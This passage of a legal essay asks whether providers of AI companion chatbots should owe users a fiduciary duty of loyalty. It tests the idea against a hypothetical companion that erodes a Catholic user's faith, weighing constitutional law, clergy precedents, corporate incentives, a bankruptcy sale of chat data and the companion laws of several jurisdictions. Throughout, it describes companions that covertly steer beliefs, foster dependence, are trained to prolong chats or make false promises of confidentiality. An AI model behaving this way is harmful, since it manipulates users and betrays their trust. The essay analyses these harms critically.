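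Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately that laws restricting speech on a subject without favouring a side might deserve more lenient review in doctors' and counsellors' offices, where there may be little risk that the government is suppressing ideas. The counselling profession's rule against imposing one's values would be a good candidate for such review if a state enforced it, since it applies to devout and atheist counsellors alike. But only these two justices signed the opinion, and they did not decide the question.

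*Chiles* creates a further difficulty for fiduciary law. The Court contrasted Colorado's law with malpractice suits, in which a patient has to prove that a breach of duty injured her, and thought that such demanding requirements may leave enough "breathing room" for protected speech. The great advantage of a duty of loyalty is that a conflict of interest breaches it even without harm. If the First Amendment requires the Catholic user to prove an injury, she again has to show that she would have kept her faith without the companion. A court could perhaps require that proof only when she challenges what the companion said, and not when she challenges the provider's training rewards and profits.

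### Whether a companion's replies are speech

All this assumes that the First Amendment covers what a companion writes. The maker of Character.AI argued that it does when Megan Garcia sued the company over her son's death. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on this ground in May 2025. According to Legal Newsline, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech.

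She said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to an article from the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, which left her free to change her mind later. She also held that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's messages. So a ban on a companion's replies could violate its users' rights even if the companion has no rights and its provider is not speaking.

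The two sides also disagreed about whether speech needs a human speaker. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes their dispute over Blackie, whose owners exhibited him as a talking cat. An appeals court had said the owners did not need to assert his free speech rights because he could "clearly speak for himself". Garcia's lawyers used the case to argue that output is speech only if it reflects a human intention to communicate a message. The company's lawyers called the comparison "misplaced".

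If courts adopted Garcia's test, it would have an odd effect on the test conversation:

- In the ideology variant, the provider has a message and trained the companion to spread it, so the replies would have the strongest claim to protection.
- In the profit variant, the provider doesn't care what the companion says about God as long as the user keeps typing, so the claim would be weakest.
- In the welfare variant, the answer would depend on whether someone at the company decided that users should give up beliefs that make them feel guilty, or the companion arrived at this by itself.
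- In the invitation variant, the provider may have no message of its own, but the user has a strong claim to receive the arguments she asked for.

Zittrain originally worried about companies that secretly promote their own politics. Under this test, the Constitution would protect those companies more than it would protect companies that unsettle people for money.

FIRE, a free speech organisation, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. *Chiles* doesn't resolve the question either, because it concerned a human speaker. A legislature would be wise to assume that courts will give a companion's replies at least some protection.

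### Why courts hear some claims against clergy

In *A Short Take on Chiles v. Salazar*, Movsesian (2026) calls *Chiles* a religious freedom case "in a free speech guise". The test conversation raises religious freedom directly. Under the First Amendment's religion clauses, American courts may not decide which religious teachings are true or what a faith requires of its members. They have had to work out how this rule applies when people say that a minister's counselling harmed them.

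In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. They argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist and had made his guilt and depression worse. The Supreme Court of California held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him. It also warned that a general duty of care for pastoral counsellors would be impractical and quite possibly unconstitutional, because courts would have to set a standard for religions that differ widely on what good counselling is.

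A judge trying to define a reasonably competent pastor would soon face questions of religious doctrine. Some churches treat despair mainly as an illness, while others treat it partly as a spiritual condition that calls for prayer and repentance. For similar reasons, US courts have generally refused to recognise clergy malpractice.

Some courts have nevertheless allowed claims that a member of the clergy breached a fiduciary duty. In *Moses v. Diocese of Colorado* (1993), an Episcopal priest had a sexual relationship with a vulnerable woman he was counselling, and the bishop took charge of the matter when he learned of it. The Supreme Court of Colorado upheld a verdict against the bishop and the diocese because the jury could find that the bishop had gained the woman's trust and then put the diocese's interests ahead of hers.

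*F.G. v. MacDonell* (1997) shows the difference most clearly. A New Jersey woman sued her rector over a sexual relationship that began during counselling. The state's Supreme Court refused to create a claim for clergy malpractice, but it allowed her fiduciary claim. For that claim, she had to show that she had trusted him, sought his counselling, and suffered an abuse of that trust, but not how a competent rector would have counselled her. She also sued a second clergyman for telling the congregation about the relationship. The court was less sure about that claim and sent it back for the trial judge to decide first whether it required interpreting church doctrine.

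These cases support Balkin's side because they show that American courts can sometimes judge loyalty where they cannot judge care. But they give only limited support to a duty about beliefs. Nobody in *Moses* or *F.G.* defended the sexual relationship as a religious practice, so the courts could condemn it without taking a view on theology. In the test conversation, by contrast, the alleged wrong is religious influence itself. Courts in some other states have rejected even the sexual misconduct claims as malpractice claims under a different name.

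### Finding disloyalty without judging doctrine

Whether a court could avoid judging religious doctrine in the test conversation depends on which meaning of loyalty it used. A best-interests test would make this hardest, because to decide whether the user was better off as a Catholic, a judge would need a view on whether Catholicism is true or at least good for people. North Carolina's proposed ban on influencing users against their best interests has this problem whenever the "result" is a change of faith. A court could limit itself to measurable harms, such as insomnia or panic attacks, but then it would have to ignore the loss the user cares about most.

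A test for conflicts of interest is much easier to apply. In the profit variant, a judge could find from the training documents that the provider rewarded longer chats, without discussing the Resurrection. The analysis would be the same if the companion had been unsettling atheists' beliefs.

Courts can also examine whether someone was honest about religion without deciding whether the religion is true. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the leaders of a movement called "I Am" faced fraud charges for raising money with claims that they could heal the sick. The trial judge let the jury consider only whether the defendants honestly believed their claims, and the Supreme Court agreed that the jury could not decide whether the claims were true. Justice Robert Jackson thought the jury should not judge even the defendants' sincerity, because it is hard to decide whether someone believes a claim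 without asking whether it is believable.

The best precedent for the ideology variant is *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), which the Supreme Court of California decided within weeks of *Nally*. Two former members of the Unification Church said that its recruiters had hidden their connection to the church while drawing them into a programme of intense religious persuasion. The court let their fraud claims proceed because it could decide whether the recruiters had lied about the church's identity without judging the church's teachings. Part of the ruling rested on the idea of "coercive persuasion", or brainwashing, which many scholars of religion reject. A companion's user would not need that theory to show that the provider had lied about its aims.

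The authorisation meaning of loyalty mostly fits these precedents, since a court would compare what the user agreed to with what the provider did. In the welfare variant, the court could make that comparison without deciding whether guilt is good for Catholics. It would have more trouble if the user had asked the companion to "help me be a better Catholic" and then complained that its advice was heretical. A judge would have to say what Catholicism teaches to find that the companion had exceeded its authority.

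### Three ways to write the rule

A legislature could apply a loyalty rule to the companion's messages, to the provider's motives and design choices, or to what the provider tells its users. The table tests a simple rule of each kind.

| Rule | Profit | Ideology | Welfare | Invitation | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message: a companion may not argue against a user's religion | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the rule exempts requests | Very poor |
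| Design: a provider may not reward a companion for longer chats or higher revenue | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Fairly good |
| Disclosure: a provider must tell users what it rewarded in training and any instructions it gave about religion | Permitted if disclosed | Permitted if disclosed | Permitted if disclosed | Permitted | Best |

The message rule would repeat Colorado's mistake, because it would let a companion tell a Catholic that her faith was sound but not that it was mistaken. The state might say that it was protecting her freedom of belief, an important interest. But a court would ask why disclosure would not be enough, and the state would struggle to prove that it had to ban the arguments.

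The default against raising doubts uninvited is a milder message rule. It is easier to defend because it applies whatever the user believes and allows anything the user requests. A provider could still object that it always protects the user's existing beliefs. With a Catholic user, for example, the assistant would need an invitation to argue against Catholicism but not to argue for it.

The default would be legally safer if the user switched it on herself. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let people order a company to stop sending them advertisements that they considered sexually provocative. It mattered that each householder, not the government, made the decision. By analogy, a law could require every companion to have a "don't challenge my beliefs" setting and to follow it. This would stop most of the steering in the profit, ideology and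 welfare variants, but only for users who switched it on, and those who didn't suspect their companion of steering them probably wouldn't.

An advantage of a rule about design is that it applies whatever the companion says. In *Chiles*, the Court gave the example of a ban on outdoor fires. A city may enforce the ban against a protester who burns a flag, because it has nothing to do with the protester's message. A ban on rewarding chat length would likewise apply even if the companion kept people talking with football gossip.

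Providers would object that publishers often choose words for profit. No court would let the government forbid a newspaper editor from picking a headline because it will sell more copies. But a newspaper editor does not spend eight months hearing one reader's confidences and advising her about them. Balkin's argument remains useful here. The relationship of trust does not weaken protection for the provider's opinions, but it can explain why the law may forbid a financial conflict of interest that would be normal at a newspaper.

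The Supreme Court has also left some room for such a rule. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social media company's choices about posts as expression when the company was applying its own content standards, but said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online. Training a companion on chat length is closer to running such a feed than to applying content standards.

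The design rule becomes much weaker if it also forbids ideological motives. People ordinarily argue because they want to change minds, and the First Amendment protects atheists and missionaries who do so. The proposed redraft of North Carolina's bill has this weakness because it would forbid influencing users towards a particular result they have not chosen. It treats all viewpoints alike, so Kagan might review it leniently, but a majority of the Court could easily see it as a ban on persuasion. A legislature could improve the bill's chances in court by limiting the ban to influence that the provider conceals. The rule would then resemble the fraud claim in *Molko* and would not forbid an openly atheist companion.

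The disclosure rule is the one most likely to survive, because the Court has approved similar rules. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, and the Court allowed the state to make him add that they might still owe court costs. Like that disclosure, "We trained this companion to prolong conversations" is a factual statement about the provider's own product that matters to customers.

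Under *NIFLA*, a legislature could not make a secular companion recite the Church's answers after every sceptical reply, because that would force the provider to promote views it rejects, as the law in that case forced pregnancy centres to advertise abortion. The notice also must not be unduly burdensome. The Court objected that a billboard reading "Choose Life" might need a 29-word government notice in as many as 13 languages. The notice that North Carolina's bill would require before every conversation could face the same objection.

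Disclosure alone would leave much of the problem in the test conversation unsolved. A user who learns in month eight that the provider profits from her doubts may already be too attached to her companion to leave. In the welfare variant, the provider could email all users about its new policy and continue as before. A legislature would do better to combine disclosure with the ban on rewarding chat length, which would protect the user in the profit variant even if she never read a notice. If the provider has no financial conflict and announces its aims openly, American law would probably let it keep trying to change her mind, although doing so would still be disloyal in Lange's sense.

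### A companion run by a church

Suppose a Catholic diocese offers its own companion. It is called a Catholic companion in the app store, prays with its users, and encourages them to stay in the Church. The diocese would have an even stronger claim to constitutional protection than a commercial provider, because it is teaching its religion and the message is plainly its own. The court in *Nally* also reasoned in part that pastoral counselling is usually voluntary and non-commercial, which would favour a free companion from a diocese over one that costs $20 a month.

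Under *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), churches still generally have to obey rules that are neutral towards religion and apply to everyone, so a ban on rewarding chat length would apply to the diocese too. If a legislature exempted churches but not an atheist society with a similar app, the society could complain that the law favoured religion, so the simplest course is to apply the same rule to both.

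The diocese would have little to disclose, since everyone who downloads a Catholic companion knows roughly what it is for. It would have more to disclose if it advertised a companion called Anna as a friendly listener but trained it to lead lonely people towards baptism. A lonely atheist who confided in Anna would be in much the same position as the recruits in *Molko*, and a court could hear a claim of deception without considering whether baptism brings salvation.

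States should be careful about checking the diocese's label. New York once made it an offence to sell food as kosher unless it met Orthodox Jewish requirements, and a federal appeals court struck the law down in 2002 because the state had to interpret those requirements. New York then passed a law requiring sellers to say who had certified the food as kosher, and the same court upheld it in 2012. A state could similarly require a "Catholic" companion to say whether a diocese, a lay group or a start-up was behind it, but could not have officials decide whether the companion's answers were faithful to Catholic teaching.

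Disputes about money and secrets would be the easiest for a court to decide. If the companion persuaded a dependent user to leave her house to the diocese, the law of undue influence could apply, as it has to gifts to religious bodies since long before *Allcard v Skinner*. If the companion told the user's parish priest that she was losing her faith, after the diocese had promised that her conversations were private, a court could enforce the promise. The case would be harder if the diocese had promised nothing and argued that its teaching obliges a priest to look after parishioners who are drifting away. A judge would then have to ask, as in the claim that the New Jersey court sent back, whether the court could decide the case without interpreting that teaching.

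## Conflicts with profit, and alternatives to fiduciary duties

Even if a loyalty law survived every constitutional challenge, the companies it covered would still have to make money. In the profit variant, the provider earns more when the Catholic user doubts. Khan and Pozen think this kind of conflict makes the fiduciary idea unworkable. They argue that a company cannot be loyal to users while its directors answer to shareholders, and that Facebook's whole business conflicts with its users' interests. They also fear that the fiduciary label would protect powerful companies from stronger rules.

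### Directors who answer to shareholders

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argue that Facebook's directors would be in an "untenable position" if the company also owed loyalty to its users, because profit and users' interests often diverge. Putting users first would conflict with the usual understanding of Delaware law. So unless a legislature changed corporate law, the duty to users would shrink until it no longer threatened the company's value.

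Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University, replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that Khan and Pozen get corporate law wrong when they predict a clash between duties to users and duties to shareholders. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, and a duty to users would be part of the law that binds the company. Delaware holds directors liable if they intentionally make the company violate its obligations, even if shareholders gain. A loyalty law would then work like a pollution law, which forbids a board to dump chemicals in a river even when dumping is cheaper. Tuch adds that financial firms already owe duties to their clients, and that neither courts nor the firms have reported such a clash.

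Tuch is right about any clear duty. If a statute forbade providers to reward a companion for longer chats, a board could not justify continuing to do so on the ground that it was profitable. His reply is weaker if the duty is vague. Delaware punishes directors who knowingly break the law, but not those who sincerely read "best interests" narrowly. Directors will usually prefer whichever plausible reading costs shareholders less, so the duty could come to require less, much as Khan and Pozen expect, without anyone breaking the law. A duty created by courts would have the same weakness at first, because until a judge held that a companion's provider was a fiduciary, the board could say that it knew of no such duty.

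### Whether fiduciary duties restrain companies at all

Tamara Piety argues in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries* that fiduciary duties have done little to prevent misconduct by corporate directors, who have long owed them. Courts rarely question a business decision if the directors took modest steps to inform themselves. A conflict of interest usually stops being a breach once the directors disclose it and enough uninvolved colleagues approve. Companies also insure their directors, and shareholders who want to sue face many procedural obstacles.

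Piety, a law professor at the University of Tulsa, gives two examples. The board of Harvey Weinstein's film company approved a contract that fined him on a rising scale for misconduct, and Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to hide how much its diesel cars polluted.

Much of this need not apply to companions. A legislature could let users sue the provider directly, without copying the rules that shield directors. Volkswagen is also an awkward example for her because the company was evading ordinary emissions rules, so the scandal counts against detailed regulation as much as against fiduciary duties. But her warning about disclosure is serious. If a provider could cure its conflict by disclosing it, as a board often can, it could notify the Catholic user in a settings menu and keep training the companion for longer chats.

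### A business that earns from attention

Khan and Pozen wrote of Facebook that "addictive user behavior is good for business". They doubt that a company with such strong incentives can be a fiduciary, or that it could comply without transforming how it makes money. Piety agrees, and describes marketing as trial and error in which companies keep whatever works, even if people intensely dislike it. A companion that learns from users' reactions automates this process and can try a different approach with each person.

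Tuch answers that self-interest is often why people need fiduciary protection. Fiduciary law has adapted before to businesses with conflicts of interest, as in asset management. If a duty forced a company to reorganise, he says, the question would be whether the change was desirable.

Tuch seems right that temptation does not disqualify anyone from being a fiduciary. A trustee's greed, for example, does not release her from her duties. But his comparison with finance assumes that a company can keep its incentives from affecting the service it provides, which is harder to do with AI companions.

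### Eliminating, neutralising or ceasing

In the profit variant, Lange's three steps for dealing with a conflict of interest would, in order, require the following:

| Step | What the provider would do |
|---|---|
| Eliminate | Stop earning more when users chat longer, and stop rewarding chat length in training |
| Neutralise | Let a team with no responsibility for revenue decide how the companion discusses religion |
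| Cease | Stop using engagement data to shape the companion |

Separate teams and independent review neutralise the conflict without removing it, because the company still has an interest in engagement. Lange also warns that changing the system's behaviour does not remove the conflict. If users complained and the provider stopped the companion from raising doubts, the companion's replies would improve, but the provider would have the same incentive in its next decision.

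Neutralising the conflict is difficult because engagement can enter training through other measures. Suppose a provider scores each reply as follows:

score = R + e × T

Here, R is the user's rating, T is how long the reply keeps her chatting, and e is the weight the provider gives to time. The provider wants R to measure B, the real benefit to her, which it cannot observe. But people may also give higher ratings to replies that hold their attention, so that R = B + k × T. The score is then:

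score = B + (k + e) × T

A provider that removes chat length from its rewards sets e to zero. But the term k × T remains, so training still favours replies that keep her talking, and the provider may not know how large k is. Lange's measures depend on engineers learning to separate the two. If they can't, the conflicted activity must stop.

Closing the companion would end the conflict, but research on Replika suggests that a dependent user might grieve for it. It seems more loyal to stop training on engagement data first, return to an older version of the model if that helps, and close the service only if nothing else works.

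### Whether a subscription would help

A flat subscription removes some of the incentive. If the Catholic user pays $20 a month however much she talks, an extra hour at midnight brings the provider no extra revenue and uses more computing power.

The provider still gains if she stays subscribed longer. If 10% of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber makes 1/0.10 = 10 payments, worth $200. If replies that feed users' doubts reduced departures to 8% a month, the average would rise to 12.5 payments, or $250. A subscription therefore weakens the incentive to prolong each chat, but the provider still has an incentive to make the companion hard to give up, which may be worse for someone who already depends on it.

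Nor would a subscription affect the ideology variant, or the flattery that comes from training on human ratings.

### A label that protects powerful companies

Khan and Pozen's broadest worry is that the fiduciary model invites "enervating complacency" about the structural power of online platforms. Legislators who declare a company a fiduciary might feel that they have dealt with it and abandon more ambitious regulation.

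Legislators do not seem complacent about chatbots so far. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, count nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. But this doesn't test the objection well, because neither the North Carolina loyalty bill nor the federal one has passed, so nobody has seen what legislators do after they make a companion's provider a fiduciary.

Advertising a product as "your fiduciary companion" could also lead users to trust the provider more and confide more in it. If enforcement were as weak as Piety expects, those users would be worse off than if they had stayed wary. Large companies would find it easier than start-ups to pay for independent reviewers, too. These are good reasons not to rely on a duty of loyalty alone, but weaker reasons to reject one, because a legislature can impose the duty and still make it easier for users to leave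 a dominant provider.

### When a companion changes hands

Character.AI, the company Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the brand, apps and AI models at auction with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid was cash. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of December.

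The buyer was formed on 13 November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep its backer secret. The judge made disclosure a condition of approving its opening bid, and the backer was revealed to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Users' accounts and chat histories would pass to the buyer. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) counts more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of the data. Before the auction, Oregon complained that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. *Character.ai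 sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions that many of these states had set.

Character.AI says that it is not selling to a data buyer, that it is transferring the histories so that people can keep using their accounts, and that it will not transfer any under-18 accounts or data. But users had reason to expect more privacy than this. Attorneys general say the company promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). In a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist said that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

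Suppose the Catholic user's companion had been on Character.AI. After the sale, it would have the same name, face and memories, but a different company would decide how it replied. Nothing suggests that Smirks and Pangs wants to influence anyone's religion, but a buyer that did could acquire companions that millions of people already trust, along with records of what those people doubt.

Lange places the duties on whoever controls the system, so the buyer would owe them from its first day. The buyer could hardly object that it had never undertaken to put users first, because keeping the companion's caring manner would again invite them to rely on it. Wrongs committed before the sale are harder to remedy. The court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims and interests, as far as bankruptcy law allows. If the user later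 discovered that the old company had rewarded doubt in training, she might be able to claim only against what was left of a bankrupt business.

Loyalty should also limit how the seller chooses a buyer. A trustee may not sell her position to the highest bidder. Lawyers may sell a practice, but the American Bar Association's model rules require them to write to each client first, and the client has 90 days to object or take her file elsewhere. A bankruptcy sale, by contrast, is meant to raise money for creditors. Jones accepts that the court wants to sell before the assets lose value, but argues that it should pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to the data behind them.

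Lange's proposals for major changes to a system would suit a sale well. They include advance notice, reasons that users can understand, a transition period and a history that users can take with them. Under these proposals, Character.AI would have to tell each user who was buying the platform and who was behind the buyer, and let her download or delete her conversations before the sale. Closing her account would not free the company to sell what she had confided, because fiduciary duties often continue long after a commercial relationship ends, as Harold Feld notes on the LPE Project blog.

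Stopping the transfer of histories altogether would protect users' privacy, but many would lose the companion they know. It seems better to transfer each adult's account locked and open it only after she has seen the buyer's name and agreed. A dependent user will probably agree to almost anything at that point, so the more important protection for her is a rule that the buyer may use the companion only for the purposes she originally accepted, even if she agrees to new ones.

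### Chatbots as products

Legislators have several alternatives to fiduciary duties. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three advocacy groups, treats chatbots as products, like chargers and airbags. It would make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care.

This removes the need to prove fault, but the Catholic user would still have to prove that the companion caused her loss of faith and that the loss was an injury. The bill does not define "injury", and its list of "covered harms" for risk assessments contains only death, suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies.

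The bill's privacy rules would help her more. A provider could not infer her emotional vulnerabilities beyond what was necessary to fulfil an express request, so it could not build a profile of which doubts upset her most. It would also need her specific consent to train on her chats. These rules would hinder the profit variant, though many users would consent if a provider asked to use their chats to "improve your companion". The rules would mostly not affect the ideology variant, because a provider can instruct the companion to be equally sceptical with every user without profiling them or training on their chats.

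Winters and colleagues' bill would ban the sale of chat logs, and its definition of a sale has no exception for a company that sells its whole business. Read literally, it would have stopped Character.AI from selling users' chat logs along with the platform unless the users had agreed. The bill would also forbid a provider to imply that a chatbot was equivalent to a licensed professional, including by calling chats confidential, whereas fiduciary law would require the provider to keep the therapist chatbot's promise of confidentiality.

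Providers would have to assess and publish the risk of emotional dependence for all users, but would have to disable the features that cause it only for users under 18.

### Enacted companion laws

According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. An August version of Gluck and Fryc's tracker lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states, but it also covers other chatbots, such as those for mental health.

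All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that five of the states also require providers to repeat the AI disclosure every three hours to users of any age. These rules do very little to limit steering, since none of them requires a provider to explain to the Catholic user why her companion keeps returning to her doubts.

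The rules on manipulation mostly protect minors. Ten of the twelve laws add protections for users under 18, generally including limits on rewards for staying online and on emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. If the user were 17, a companion in these states might have to stop telling her that her priest wouldn't understand, but it could still make a long series of friendly, accurate arguments against her religion.

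California and New York have since gone further, again for children. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law on 10 September. From July 2027, it requires companies that let children use their companions to assess risks, pay for independent audits and switch off long-term memory by default (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone these protections, so some adults may benefit too.

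A June version of SB 1119 came closer to a rule about beliefs. It would have required measures to stop companions from being "excessively sycophantic" with children. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) defines this as validating a user's wishes to increase engagement, to an extent likely to impair her autonomy, decisions or choice. This describes harmful flattery well, but even this definition would miss most of the profit variant, because a companion that unsettles a believer is not validating her wishes.

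New York's new law bans a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s from 1 January 2027. Penalties could include shutting the chatbot down, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act protects adults too. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban covers a technique only if it materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing her ability to make an informed decision, and leads her to a decision that she would not otherwise have made and that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It has applied since February 2025. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) notes that EU lawmakers have since reached political agreement on the Digital Omnibus, a package that modifies and simplifies parts of the Act.

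The ideology variant is probably deceptive in this sense, since the provider offers company while concealing its campaign. In the profit variant, a lack of intent to distort decisions would not be a sufficient defence, because the ban covers a technique's effects as well as its objectives. But the Act concerns behaviour and decisions, and quietly ceasing to believe in God may not count as a decision, though leaving the Church does. The requirement of significant harm also revives the dispute about whose standard of her good should count, since in the welfare variant the provider would say that she was sleeping better.

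China regulates companions more directly. Five government bodies issued measures on "human-like interaction services" on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). China Daily reports that the measures strengthen protections for minors and the elderly and set up security assessments and algorithm filing. They also ban content that harms national security, honour or interests, or that incites the overthrow of the socialist system.

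Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes an earlier draft, which would have barred content involving illegal religious activities. Under a rule like that, a companion might break the law by encouraging a Catholic to attend an unregistered church, but not by talking her out of her faith. The draft would also have forbidden providers to make addiction or control over users' psychology a design goal, which is a better idea and resembles a duty of loyalty. The ban on religious content instead protects the state's preferences about what users believe, and a provider that obeyed it could be steering them.

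### Developers' own rules

Some developers have published rules about how their models should treat users' beliefs. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to avoid manipulation, to be wary of promoting their own views, and to respect users' right to reach their own conclusions. It also asks them not to encourage reliance that isn't in a user's genuine interest.

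These rules come closer to covering the test conversation than any of the laws do, because they apply to adults and concern beliefs as well as purchases and crises. A model that followed them would not raise doubts about God to prolong a chat, but it could still give the Catholic user the case against her religion if she asked.

However, a model may not follow a published rule. The developer also writes the rule, can change it, and judges whether its own model complies. And a different company often builds the companion using the developer's model. According to OpenAI's announcement, most of the Spec consists of guidelines that users and outside developers can override. If a guideline on religious neutrality were among these, a companion company could override it with hidden instructions.

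Fiduciary law could make such rules more useful. A company that publicly promises not to steer people invites them to rely on it, which is evidence of the undertaking that Lange's argument requires. A court could then hold the company to its own standard, and editing the document later would not excuse earlier breaches. But companies might respond by publishing less.

### What a fiduciary duty would add

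| Approach | Effect on steering an adult's beliefs | What a fiduciary duty would add |
|---|---|---|
| People-First Chatbot Bill | Restricts emotional profiling and training on chats | A breach without profiling or proof of injury |
| State companion laws | Almost none, since the rules on manipulation mostly protect minors | Protection for adults |
| EU AI Act | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | A breach without harm, and a duty to reveal conflicts |
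| China's measures | Ban content that the state considers dangerous | A duty owed to the user |
| Developers' rules | Discourage steering by the developer's own models | Enforcement by someone outside the company |

A fiduciary duty would mostly duplicate the rules on disclosing that a companion is artificial, responding to suicidal messages, and selling chat logs. Specific rules are better here because providers know in advance what they must do. A legislature could also ban rewards for longer chats without imposing fiduciary duties, and that ban might do more to address the conflict with profit than a general duty of loyalty. Fiduciary duties would leave gaps in privacy protection because, as Feld points out, cars, thermostats and data brokers collect personal information without any relationship of trust.

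The duty would be most useful for conduct that nobody thought to ban. Suppose a wealthy donor who dislikes religion pays a companion company to make its characters slightly more sceptical about God. The company doesn't profile users, try to prolong chats or advertise a product, and no user could prove that she lost her faith because of the payment, so hardly any of the specific rules would clearly apply. But a trustee may not let an outsider pay her to change how she treats a beneficiary. A company bound by the same duty would breach it as soon as it let the payment shape the companion, even if no user stopped believing.
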